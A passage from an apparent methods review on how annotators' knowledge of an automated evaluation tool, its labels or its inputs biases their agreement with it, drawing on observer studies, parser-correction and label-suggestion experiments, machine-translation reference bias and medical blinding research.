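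In *Field Evaluation of Observer Bias*, Skindrud (1973) sent seven women to observe family life in the homes of ordinary families and of families in a treatment programme for problem behaviour. Five of them knew which families were which and whether treatment had begun, and two did not. The five observers' records were not significantly biased towards what they might have expected of each family. During overt checks, though, they reported more deviant behaviour than the other two in all kinds of family. Skindrud suggests that information about a study may sensitise observers to the behaviours it concerns. With only seven observers, the two groups may also have differed from the start. If Skindrud is right, an annotator who learns that a study is about deception might flag more deception everywhere, which could raise or lower agreement with the tool, depending on how often the tool flags it.

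Lipinski's review of the literature describes experiments by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in which students who ran a study tended to obtain the results they had been led to expect. But when the students felt that someone was bribing them to produce a particular result, they tended to report the opposite. This suggests that a visible push towards one answer may make annotators overcorrect, though the parallel is loose because the students were running experiments on other people, not labelling a fixed recording.

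### When the assessor is a program

The Romanczyk result applies most naturally to annotators who know a simple rule and know that researchers will compare their labels with its output. Someone who has read a refusal detector's phrase list can apply it at least as easily as an observer can apply a colleague's view of coughing. Annotators who have read an LLM judge's prompt could adopt a criterion from it, such as treating partial answers as refusals, but they could not copy the judge's less predictable labels for doubtful replies.

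Researchers could repeat the two-assessor design with two refusal detectors, one that searches for phrases and one that checks whether the reply contains what the user requested. All annotators would learn both rules. Half would expect to be compared with the first detector and half with the second, and the researchers would calculate everyone's agreement with both. If annotators borrow criteria, each half should agree more with the detector it expects. Another group that knows neither rule would show how much knowing the rules changes agreement, which the 1973 experiment did not test.

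The old effect sizes are a poor guide to what such an experiment would find. The observers recorded live or taped behaviour as it happened, using up to 33 categories, and missed an entry if their attention lapsed. An annotator can read a reply twice before choosing between two labels. Taplin and Reid found that agreement tended to be lower on stretches of tape where the behaviour was more varied (a correlation of −0.52), so extra care may improve agreement less when replies are short and there are only two labels. Annotators who know the tool's criteria could still use them to decide doubtful replies.

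Observers in these experiments also answered to people rather than to an automated tool. Those who trained under the professor in charge of Taplin and Reid's project agreed with the standard significantly less often than those who trained under two graduate students. Taplin and Reid tentatively suggest that the professor, who had run the first study of observer drift, somehow conveyed an expectation that reliability would fall. Annotators who are checked against a phrase list may still want to please the researcher who wrote it.

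The strongest reason for caution in applying these experiments to annotators is that the assessor's check tested the observer. Low agreement with the assessor counted as poor work, and Taplin and Reid dropped six trainees who could not master the code. A validation study tests the tool, so annotators gain nothing obvious by matching it. That changes if the researchers use the tool's verdicts to screen annotators, decide whose labels to keep or set their pay, because annotators then have the same reason to learn how the tool judges as the observers had to learn how the assessor did.

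## Experiments that show annotators the tool's labels or its information

Later experiments look more like a modern validation study, because the annotators label text and might drift towards a standard that comes from software. The researchers showed annotators the software's labels, its explanations or the information it used, and looked for changes in the annotators' own labels. They did not teach annotators how the software worked.

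### Correcting a parser's output

People who build collections of labelled sentences often have a program label the text first and then correct its mistakes. Marcus and colleagues tested this method in 1993 for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences. Annotators who tagged parts of speech from scratch agreed with each other on 92.8% of words, while those who corrected a program's tags agreed on 96.5%. Marcus and colleagues concluded that correcting was faster and better. But seeing the program's tags might also have pulled annotators towards the same answers, an effect called anchoring.

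Berzak, Huang and colleagues tested for anchoring in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016). They used five trained students and 360 sentences, almost 7,000 words, from essays by learners of English. For every word, the students gave its part of speech, the word it depends on, and the grammatical relation between the two. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" as its object. The experiment used two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that work out this structure.

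Four students worked on each sentence. One labelled it from scratch and a second corrected that student's labels. A third corrected the Turbo parser's output and a fourth corrected the RBG parser's. The students who made corrections did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they saw, or how the program worked. Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three sets of corrected labels. The scores below are the share of words for which the parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

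| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected from a student's labels | 82.29% | 82.05% |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | 89.16% | 84.86% |
| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.42% | 87.87% |

The two parsers, Turbo and RBG, scored equally well against labels that students had started from scratch. Each parser scored higher than the other against labels that students had made by correcting its output, by 4.3 points for Turbo and 3.5 for RBG. The other parser also scored higher against these labels than against the ones started from scratch, by about 2.5 points on average. The two parsers gave the same answer for 87% of words, so a student who accepted Turbo's label had often accepted RBG's as well.

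In the simple model described earlier, the share of labels that the tool determines, *a*, equals the share of disagreements that disappear. These scores give an *a* of 39% for Turbo and 32% for RBG.

A higher score would be legitimate if the parser had saved the students from careless slips. To check this, for each sentence, the fifth student, who had not worked on it, ranked the competing labels wherever the three sets differed, without knowing their source. These judges preferred the labels that a student had started from scratch in 57% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the parser and the type of label, and five of the six results were statistically significant. Correcting a parser's output had therefore produced slightly worse labels. Marcus and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had compared corrected tags with tags made from scratch that nobody had reviewed.

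Most of the damage came from labels that only one parser had proposed and a student had approved. The judges preferred the alternative to these labels 74% to 85% of the time, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the same label. Many of the labels proposed by both parsers were presumably defensible either way, and the students had settled on the parsers' answer. This raises the parsers' scores without making the labels noticeably worse, so a check on label quality alone could miss the effect.

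The students were experienced, which Berzak and colleagues expected to weaken anchoring. But anchoring affected even the comparison set, because the second student had kept about 95% of the first student's labels. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people could review the labels on which several parsers agree and label the rest from scratch. This would save time when producing training data, but reference labels made this way would still favour the answers that parsers share.

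### Suggested labels that were nearly always right

Seeing a tool's labels can also make annotators more accurate. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 21 social science students into three groups of seven. The students labelled tweets as supporting, opposing or merely commenting on government measures against Covid-19, or as unrelated to them. One group saw only the tweets. Another also saw labels suggested by a model that the researchers had trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The third group started with suggestions from the same model, but in the second round the researchers retrained it on each student's labels as the student worked.

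Every student labelled 60 control tweets for which the researchers had expert labels. The students without suggestions matched the experts on 71% of them, compared with 91% for those with the fixed model and 83% for those with the retrained one. Agreement within the groups, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.48 without suggestions, 0.78 with the fixed model and 0.65 with the retrained one. The figures for the retrained model exclude one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion.

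The fixed model's suggestions matched the expert label on 97% of the control tweets, but the model was right on only 68% of tweets held out from training. The figure for the control tweets was probably higher because they came from the expert-labelled set that the researchers had used to build the model. A student could therefore score well on the control tweets just by accepting the suggestions.

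The near-perfect suggestions allow a rough estimate of how far the students moved towards the tool. Students who saw no suggestions must have matched the fixed model on 68% to 74% of the control tweets, and students who saw its suggestions must have matched it on 88% to 94%. Agreement with the tool therefore rose by about 20 points and roughly two-thirds of the disagreements disappeared, which made the labels more accurate but less independent.

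If students had come to trust the model more over time, they should have accepted more of its suggestions in the second round, but acceptance barely changed. It went from 73% to 72% with the fixed model and from 68% to 69% with the retrained one. Students also rejected many obvious mistakes, such as when the model labeled a joke about a door lock in Hamburg as a comment on government policy. Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical, and they cite several earlier studies that found no measurable bias among expert annotators. But the steady acceptance rate shows only that students' reliance on the suggestions did not grow, since the rate would be just as steady if the suggestions had influenced them equally in both rounds.

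### Early experience of the tool's accuracy

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool's early performance affects how people treat its later suggestions. They recruited 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each of ten screens showed a table and a figure, and asked whether the figure, "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them decide where the errors went. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven tables, four with a wrong suggestion and three with a correct one.

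The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to accuracy on the remaining seven, or to how often participants accepted wrong suggestions or rejected correct ones. Because the sample was large, this is fairly strong evidence against a lasting first impression of this kind. Participants may have arrived with firm views about AI or judged each table separately, and some may have missed the early errors.

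All participants saw the suggestions, so this result does not show that seeing a verdict is harmless. The experiment varied how reliable the first few verdicts were. Other results suggest that some people did rely on the suggestions. Among the participants who had answered a survey on attitudes to AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views accepted more of the wrong figures. Participants caught about 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the definitions in the instructions. Without a blind group, it is unclear how many of those harder errors they would have made unaided.

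Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, which led them to reject fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, than the other half. A validation study could raise agreement with the tool in the same way if it shows annotators the tool's verdict and asks them for a justification only when they disagree.

### An explanation without its label

Researchers can hide a tool's label from annotators and still show them its reasons. Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closing the Loop*, where 11 volunteers decided whether each of 200 Instagram posts was sponsored. Some volunteers saw only the caption. Others also saw the words that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had marked as relevant and its short explanation, but not its label. Readers could often have guessed the label anyway. For example, one explanation listed a brand's account name as a key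 indicator and described a discount code as a sign of a partnership.

Seven people labelled the posts without explanations and eight labelled them with explanations. Four people did both. The table gives the share of posts on which each group's majority label matched GPT-3.5's.

| Group | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators | 85.5% | 90.5% |
| Legal experts (two different people in each condition) | 77.5% | 92.0% |
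| Non-experts | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| The four who labelled both ways | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Agreement with the model rose in every group. It rose most among the legal experts, but each condition had two different experts, so much of that rise may reflect differences between the individuals. The comparison within the same four people is more informative, although they had already seen the posts when they labelled them the second time.

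Bertaglia and colleagues report more mixed evidence of bias. They inferred bias only where annotators' agreement with GPT-3.5 grew much faster than the share of posts they labelled "sponsored". This happened among the four people who labelled both ways, whose agreement grew by 10.8% in relative terms while their share of "sponsored" labels grew by 2.6%. In the other groups, the two grew by more similar proportions, which they did not consider a clear sign of bias.

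That test could easily miss an influence. If the explanations lead people to label more posts as sponsored, both figures will rise. The researchers had also instructed GPT-3.5 to favour "sponsored" when it was unsure, to offset its tendency to miss advertisements. Annotators who followed its explanations could therefore have partly adopted its threshold for calling a post sponsored, which is part of how the tool works, without seeing the instruction.

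The explanations helped the four people who labelled both ways recognise more of the posts with an explicit advertising hashtag, from 97% to all of them. The share of posts to which all members of a group gave the same label also rose by 8 percentage points. The study has no settled correct answer for posts without such a hashtag, so it cannot show whether moving towards GPT-3.5 made those labels better.

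All eight people who saw explanations found the highlighted words helpful, but only three found the reasoning helpful. The experiment did not test whether anyone then used the highlighted words as a rule for later posts.

### Information that a rule uses

Annotators can also share a tool's input without seeing any of its output. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (Hofmann, Troiano and Klinger, 2021) used short descriptions of events that had made the writer feel an emotion, such as abseiling down a cliff or getting a new job. The task was to judge how the writer had appraised the event, including whether it was pleasant, took effort, or was the writer's own responsibility. The tool was a simple rule that ignored the text and derived its answers from the name of the emotion, using associations from earlier psychological research. For fear, its output was that the event took effort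 and was not pleasant.

Two annotators answered these questions for 210 texts with the emotion hidden, and again six months later with the emotion shown. The experiment varied whether they saw the rule's input, which is not one of the six kinds of knowledge listed earlier. The closest kind is knowledge of the tool's workings, but whether the annotators knew the rule did not vary.

Average kappa with the rule rose from 0.44 to 0.48 for one annotator and from 0.54 to 0.58 for the other. Kappa rose by about 0.15 for both annotators on whether the writer wanted to attend to the event, but fell from 0.50 to 0.35 for one annotator on whether the writer felt certain of what was happening.

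Kappa between the two annotators rose more, from 0.55 to 0.68. Knowing the emotion evidently helped them understand the events in the same way, but only part of their new agreement brought them closer to the rule. In the abseiling example, once they knew the writer had felt fear, they agreed that the event was unpleasant and took effort. That is a sensible inference from relevant evidence, and it is also the rule's answer.

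The same information can therefore improve labels and make them less independent of the tool, and this experiment cannot separate the two effects. It also cannot rule out an effect of practice, since both annotators saw the emotion only in the second round. Still, whether annotators see the emotion affects how well a tool appears to perform. Hofmann and colleagues trained a classifier on the rule's labels and tested it on 1,001 texts that one annotator had labelled both ways. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.74 against the labels made with the emotion hidden and 0.78 against those made with it shown.

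The simple model makes it possible to put these experiments on a common scale, as the share of disagreements with the tool that disappear.

| What annotators saw | Agreement without it | Agreement with it | Disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo's labels (Berzak and colleagues) | 82.3% | 89.2% | 39% |
| RBG's labels (Berzak and colleagues) | 82.1% | 87.9% | 32% |
| Suggested labels for German tweets, fixed model | About 71% | About 91% | Roughly two-thirds |
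| GPT-3.5's explanations, same four people (Bertaglia and colleagues) | 78.5% | 87.0% | 40% |
| The emotion, first annotator (Hofmann and colleagues) | Kappa 0.44 | Kappa 0.48 | 7% |
| The emotion, second annotator (Hofmann and colleagues) | Kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.58 | 9% |

The tasks and annotators differ too much for a firm ranking, but labels and explanations seem to have had a much larger effect than the input alone. The effect of knowing how a tool works could fall anywhere in this range, depending on how well that knowledge lets annotators predict the tool's labels.

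### Do reference translations bias the people who use them?

Machine translation researchers still disagree about shared information. Many automatic metrics score a translation by comparing it with a reference translation made by a person. BLEU, the best known, counts the word sequences that the two have in common. Human assessors have often used a reference translation too, so that they need to know only one language. If assessors reward translations for resembling the reference, their scores may agree with the metric's partly because both depend on the same text.

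Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, asked 25 assessors to rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning was preserved in 100 machine translations from Chinese into English. Twenty of them worked in four groups of five, and each group used a different professional translation as its reference. The other five read Chinese and compared the machine translations with the original. The assessors therefore saw different comparison texts, which are inputs to the metric, but did not differ in what they knew about its verdicts or how it calculates them.

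One machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you." Assessors whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average score of 3.4. The other groups, whose references were worded differently, such as "But you can't choose that", gave it average scores of 2.0 to 2.8.

Across all 100 translations, average kappa was 0.197 between assessors with the same reference, 0.163 between assessors with different references and 0.190 between those who used the Chinese original. The groups' average ratings ranged from 1.98 to 2.74, depending on the reference. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias assessors and recommended comparing translations with the source text. They chose sentences for which an automatic metric's scores varied most between references, so any effect on typical sentences could be smaller.

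Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same ratings in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* and disputed the conclusion, mainly because of the margins of error around the kappa averages. Fomicheva and Specia had estimated these margins by repeatedly drawing random sets of assessor pairs and measuring how much the average varied. According to Ma and colleagues, they drew too few sets, made each set too small, drew the pairs in a way that understated the variation, and then reported margins that were narrower still. When Ma and colleagues corrected these steps, the margins for "same reference" and "different reference" overlapped.

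Ma and colleagues also compared the kappas of individual pairs of assessors. The kappas differed significantly in 13% of comparisons between a pair who shared a reference and a pair who did not, and in 12% of comparisons between pairs of the same kind. The differences in average rating were no more convincing. The four groups' averages spanned 0.76 points, but the individual averages of five people using the same reference could span as much as 0.97. A group might have rated translations generously because of who was in it, regardless of its reference.

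The researchers then ran their own experiment, in which crowd workers rated translations against a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. After screening out inconsistent raters, the researchers found no significant evidence of reference bias.

The objection is valid against the word "strongly", because a difference of 0.034 in kappa is small even if it is real, and 25 people are too few to estimate it precisely. The uncertainty may be larger than either analysis suggests, because the same person appears in several pairs. But overlapping margins do not show that the references had no effect, and the original data are compatible with a modest one.

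Neither side's kappa analysis measures whether assessors agree more with a metric when they share its reference, although this matters most for validating a tool. Fomicheva and Specia's averages weakly suggest that a reference affects human ratings and BLEU scores differently, since the reference that produced the highest human ratings produced the lowest BLEU score. With only four references, and a different group of people for each, this could easily be chance.

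### Assessment against the source text

Some researchers adopted source-based assessment before the dispute was settled. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), bilingual annotators saw the original and a candidate translation and rated how accurately the candidate conveyed the original's meaning. The researchers chose this method expressly to avoid reference bias. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) reports that the 2019 competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) still used both methods. Assessors judged translations from English into German and Russian against the source, but translations from German into English against a reference.

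Working from the source also lets assessors rate the human translation alongside the machine translations, which is impossible when that translation is the standard. But Ma and colleagues argue that assessors find the task harder and slower without a reference, and that differences in how well assessors know the source language may make their ratings less consistent.

Changing the method may not change which systems rank highest. In *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), professional translators assessed a set of English–German systems with both methods, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.90. However, the 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be much weaker. *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025) likewise found that assessors who saw the surrounding context but not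 the source text reached results comparable to those of bilingual assessors.

The reference itself may also be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT campaigns in which annotators had marked errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. The human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair.

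Kim and colleagues then corrupted good references, for instance by replacing the name of the painter Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, and scored the same machine translations against the clean and corrupted versions. When names were swapped, even the two most robust metrics scored the translation higher against the corrupted reference in about a quarter of cases. Two native speakers per language, who could see the source, compared the two versions and preferred the clean reference 99.8% of the time, calling the rest ties.

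An assessor who has only the Picasso version, by contrast, might mark down a translation that correctly names Siso. Kim and colleagues tested metrics, not assessors working from a bad reference, so it remains unknown whether assessors would make the same mistakes. They also say that Ma and colleagues found stronger bias among annotators with low-quality references, which is hard to reconcile with Ma and colleagues' own summary of their results.

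## What medical research shows about unblinded assessment

Medical researchers have studied unblinded judgement for decades because the reference standard for checking a new test often depends on a person's interpretation. In 1975, for example, researchers compared Doppler ultrasound, which measures blood flow, with venography, an X-ray of the veins, for detecting blood clots. They did not report whether the people who read the venograms already knew the ultrasound results, a criticism that Pavlou and colleagues trace to a 1978 paper.

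Medicine has many blinded and unblinded studies of the same test or treatment, so researchers can estimate how much blinding matters. In the unblinded studies, assessors knew a test's result or which treatment a patient had received. None of the studies varied what assessors knew about how a test worked, so they apply only by analogy to annotators who know how an evaluation tool works.

### Unblinded studies of diagnostic tests

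Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, examined 184 studies of 218 tests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, drew their studies from 31 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one question. Both teams wanted to know whether studies with a particular design flaw report higher accuracy than other studies of the same test. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

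sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

A test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Dividing the ratio from studies with a flaw by the ratio from studies without it gives the relative diagnostic odds ratio. A value above 1 means that the flawed studies reported higher accuracy. Pavlou and colleagues list these values, with 95% confidence intervals:

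| Flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of blinding | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |
| New test forms part of the reference standard | Not studied | 1.4 (0.7–2.8) |
| Different patients get different reference standards | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Sample has too many severe cases or very healthy people | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |

Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 80% in blinded studies, and that lack of blinding changes both equally. The estimate from Lijmer and colleagues would then raise both to 82%, or to 85% at the upper end of the interval. The estimate from Rutjes and colleagues would raise them to 81%, with an interval from 78% to 83%. The average effect could therefore be zero or a few percentage points. The choice of patients seems to matter more.

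An average can hide larger effects in individual studies. A test with 90% sensitivity and 64% specificity has the same diagnostic odds ratio, 16, as a test with 80% for both, so the ratio could stay the same if lack of blinding raised one measure and lowered the other. Pavlou and colleagues expect more bias when reading a test takes subjective judgement, and Rutjes and colleagues warn that the effect of a design flaw may vary between situations.

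It is also unclear how well the figures apply to annotators. Pavlou and colleagues list the figures under information bias and give no separate figure for diagnostic review bias, the kind that affects annotators who have seen the tool's verdicts.

### How answers leaked into tests of police drug examinations

Information can leak between a test and its reference standard even if the people conducting each one don't see the other's results. Kane (2013), in *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation*, found several such leaks in the three studies that American prosecutors commonly cite as proof that police drug examinations work. In these examinations, a specially trained officer questions and examines a driver, then gives an opinion on whether a drug has impaired the driver and which category it belongs to. Kane assessed the studies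 using QUADAS, a list of 14 questions about flaws in diagnostic studies.

In a 1985 laboratory study by Bigelow, researchers gave volunteers known doses of drugs and asked police officers to identify what each volunteer had taken. The dosing record was the reference standard. The researchers told the officers beforehand which categories of drug to expect, and the officers could choose only among four categories and a placebo. On the road, an officer would also have to consider other drugs, illness and poor coordination. The officers did not know what any volunteer had received, but they had fewer wrong answers to choose from. An annotator who learns how researchers selected the outputs gets similar help.

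The other two studies, by Compton and Adler, tested drivers whom police had already arrested, and compared the officers' opinions with blood or urine tests. The officers could ask drivers whether they had taken drugs, and Adler recorded 434 confessions and 682 drug predictions. Kane calculates that if officers predicted a drug every time a driver confessed, 64% of the predictions followed a confession. Including predictions that followed a search that turned up drugs could raise the share to at most 80%. Some of the apparent accuracy may therefore have come from what drivers admitted or carried, although prosecutors present a correct prediction as proof that the officer recognised signs of impairment.

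In both field studies, the officers' opinions also determined which laboratory tests were done. Compton had blood tested for two of the drugs only when an officer had predicted them, and Adler likewise ordered tests for specific drugs to match the predictions. With few exceptions, drivers whom officers judged unimpaired had no laboratory test. Even an objective laboratory can miss a drug that nobody ordered a test for. Similarly, annotators in a validation study cannot discover what the tool missed if they review only the outputs it flagged.

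The scoring was also a problem. Adler reported that laboratory analysis supported 83.5% of decisions, but a decision counted as supported if the officer named one drug correctly, even if the officer also named a wrong drug and missed another. Officers correctly predicted the laboratory findings for only 43% of drivers. Compton reported that officers were right 94% of the time when they said a driver had taken drugs, but they said this of all 173 drivers, 94% of whom had drugs in their blood. Kane points out that an officer who decided by tossing a coin would also have been right in 94% of the cases where it came up "drugs".

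Kane was the only reviewer and did not estimate how much each flaw changed the results. The paper is also inconsistent about whether officers in the field studies knew the laboratory results when they formed their opinions. Its table of answers indicates that they did, but according to the text, the results were not yet available.

### Assessors who know which treatment a patient received

Far more evidence comes from randomised trials of treatments, where an outcome assessor decides whether each patient has improved. An unblinded assessor knows who received the new treatment, and is in a similar position to an annotator who knows which system wrote an output and hopes that system will do well.

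Researchers usually express the effect of blinding as a ratio of odds ratios. They divide the treatment effect in unblinded trials by the effect in blinded trials, and arrange the figures so that a result below 1 means the unblinded trials made the treatment look better. If blinded assessment gives an odds ratio of 0.80 for remaining ill, a ratio of 0.64 means that unblinded assessment would give 0.51, making a modest benefit look large.

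*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies of this kind and reported two results that seem to conflict. The ratio was 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, a substantial exaggeration. It was 1.01, or practically no effect, in a pooled analysis of four studies that mixed subjective and objective outcomes.

The gap between 0.64 and 1.01 could arise because knowledge of the treatment biases subjective judgements but not objective ones, because the two figures come from different kinds of comparison, or for both reasons. The 0.64 comes from a single study that compared blinded and unblinded assessments of the same outcome within each trial, whereas the four studies behind the 1.01 compared some trials with others.

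Two other large analyses complicate the picture. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined evidence from 47 studies. The Risk of Bias in Evidence Synthesis (ROBES) study, which Savović, Turner and colleagues (2017) report in *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, covered 2,443 trials. These are the main results for yes-or-no outcomes:

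| Analysis | Comparison | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Page and colleagues, one study, subjective outcomes | Within trials | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Page and colleagues, four studies, mixed outcomes | Between trials | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Pitre and colleagues, three studies | Within trials | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues, twelve studies | Between trials | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
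| Pitre and colleagues, one study, adjusted for other flaws | Between trials | 1.04 (0.88–1.22) |
| Savović and colleagues, blinding of patients, staff and assessors together | Between trials | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) |

The within-trial results are compatible, since the interval from Pitre and colleagues lies inside the wide one that Page and colleagues report. The larger body of evidence suggests a smaller effect than 0.64. Pitre and colleagues rate the certainty of their within-trial result as moderate, that of the unadjusted comparison between trials as low, and that of the adjusted comparison as very low.

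They also say that studies comparing assessments within trials found larger effects than studies comparing different trials. For assessors, their figures support this only when the within-trial estimate of 0.86 is compared with the adjusted between-trial estimate of 1.04. The unadjusted between-trial estimate, 0.82, shows a slightly larger effect than 0.86.

The MetaBLIND study of 2020 found no evidence that trials with and without blinding produce different results. According to Pitre and colleagues, its estimates were so imprecise that unblinded trials could still exaggerate or underestimate treatment effects, so the study does not establish that blinding is unnecessary. Pitre and colleagues also credit it with prompting a more nuanced treatment of missing blinding in the tool for judging trials endorsed by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence.

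### Why comparisons within a trial are stronger

The ROBES results for deaths show how comparing different trials can mislead. Trials without adequate blinding exaggerated the effect of treatment on deaths from any cause as much as its effect on subjective outcomes (a ratio of 0.83 for both). Deciding whether a patient has died requires no interpretation, so biased assessment cannot explain the result for deaths. The analysis did not separate the blinding of assessors from that of patients and staff, so doctors who knew the treatment may have cared for the two groups differently, or the trials may have had other faults.

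Such faults tend to occur together. In ROBES, trials with adequate blinding had 2.9 times the odds of adequate allocation concealment, which prevents recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. When Savović and colleagues adjusted for this and two other flaws, the overall ratio only moved from 0.87 to 0.88. But they could adjust only for flaws that reviewers had recorded, and the reviewers had applied different standards. They also counted trials with unclear blinding as if they had none.

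BRANDO, an earlier analysis by many of the same researchers, used trained methodologists to judge the trials. For trials without double blinding, it found a ratio of 0.77 for subjective outcomes and 1.07 for deaths, a pattern closer to what biased assessment would produce. Savović and colleagues suggest that errors in the routine judgements may have diluted their own estimates.

Comparisons between trials can also hide a real effect. Pitre and colleagues point out that researchers may be more careful to blind trials in which they expect bias, so the unblinded trials would be those in which blinding matters least. Blinding can also fail during a trial, for instance when a side effect reveals the treatment, which makes blinded trials more like unblinded ones. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covers dental treatment, found that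 effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32) in trials that did not blind both patients and assessors. The same doubts apply to this result because it also comes from comparing trials, and it cannot separate the effect of what patients knew from the effect of what assessors knew.

When two assessors judge the same patients and only one knows the treatments, differences in patients, care and trial quality cannot explain why their results differ. Annotation studies can use the same design by having annotators who know how the evaluation tool works and annotators who don't label the same outputs. Comparing published kappas from blinded and unblinded studies would have the same weaknesses as comparing separate trials, because the studies could differ in other ways too.

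Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within a trial can still mislead if the two groups differ in other ways. One of the three studies in the pooled estimate of 0.86 compared local investigators with blinded central reviewers in cancer trials, and found that the local investigators overestimated how many patients had responded to treatment. But the local investigators may also have met the patients and known their histories. Randomly assigning annotators to the informed and naive groups would remove most differences of this kind.

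The pooled within-trial estimate also rests on only 83 trials, compared with 1,579 for the unadjusted comparison between trials. Still, results for other kinds of outcome are in the same direction. In the studies that Page and colleagues reviewed, unblinded assessors exaggerated effects on subjective numerical scales by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). For the time until an event, such as a relapse, the equivalent ratio was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93).

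In one group of trials, unblinded assessors tended instead to make the new treatment look worse, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82), though the interval just includes no effect. These trials compared a new oral form of a drug with the established intravenous form for cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection. If the result is real, the assessors may have trusted the established method more, much as an annotator who distrusts a tool may label against it.

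ROBES also found that the bias varied more for subjective outcomes than for deaths. If the bias follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the ROBES estimates of its average and spread imply that the ratio would lie between about 0.57 and 1.20 for 95% of medical questions with subjective outcomes. A single correction factor for missing blinding would therefore be wrong for many studies, and would sometimes shift the result in the wrong direction.

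### What medical rules ask about blinding

Medical researchers use two kinds of checklist. Risk-of-bias tools help reviewers judge how well researchers carried out a study, and reporting guidelines tell researchers what to describe in a paper. QUADAS, the tool that Kane used, belongs to the first kind. Several of its 14 questions concern independence between the new test and the reference standard:

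- Did the readers of the new test know the reference results?
- Did the readers of the reference standard know the new test's results?
- Was the reference standard independent of the new test, so that neither formed part of the other?
- Did readers have the same clinical information as they would have in practice?

None of the 14 questions covers whether the people who set the reference standard knew how the new test worked. One covers whether the researchers described the new test in enough detail for others to repeat it. Researchers can describe a tool fully and still blind annotators to how it works, because they can withhold its prompt or phrase list until the annotators have finished and then publish it in full.

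The current version, QUADAS-2, groups its questions under patient selection, the new test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of the study. As Pavlou and colleagues apply it, blinding again means that neither set of readers knows the other's results. *Systematic review and network meta-analysis of performance of the Sapporo criteria*, a review of criteria for an autoimmune disease, used the tool to rate one study as having a high risk of bias because its readers had used the new test's results to interpret the reference standard. It rated the risk as unclear for four other studies because their papers did not report whether those readers had been blind.

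Reporting guidelines exist partly to prevent such gaps. STARD is the general guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and some specialties have adapted it. Pigg, Nagendrababu and colleagues (2024) present a 66-item version for root canal dentistry in *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*. One item is that researchers explain the principles of a new diagnostic technology, including any algorithm, in the paper's introduction. It does not require them to say whether the people who set the reference standard also knew how the technology worked.

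For most medical tests, hiding the result from assessors is enough, even if they know how the test works. A radiologist who understands Doppler ultrasound cannot work out a patient's ultrasound result by looking at a venogram. Annotators who know an automated tool's rule, however, can often work out its verdict. Medical software that reads images falls in between, because the expert who sets the reference label may look at the same scan but could rarely calculate the program's output from it. Rules specific to such software may be stricter than QUADAS, so anyone validating it should check STARD-AI, PROBAST+AI and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on detection software for requirements about what those experts may know.

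## What validation studies of AI evaluation tools show

Four recent validation studies asked people to judge outputs both with and without seeing the tool's verdicts. None varied what annotators knew about how the tool works, but they show how much the reported agreement depends on when annotators see the verdicts and what they are asked to do with them.

### Accepting a verdict and producing one

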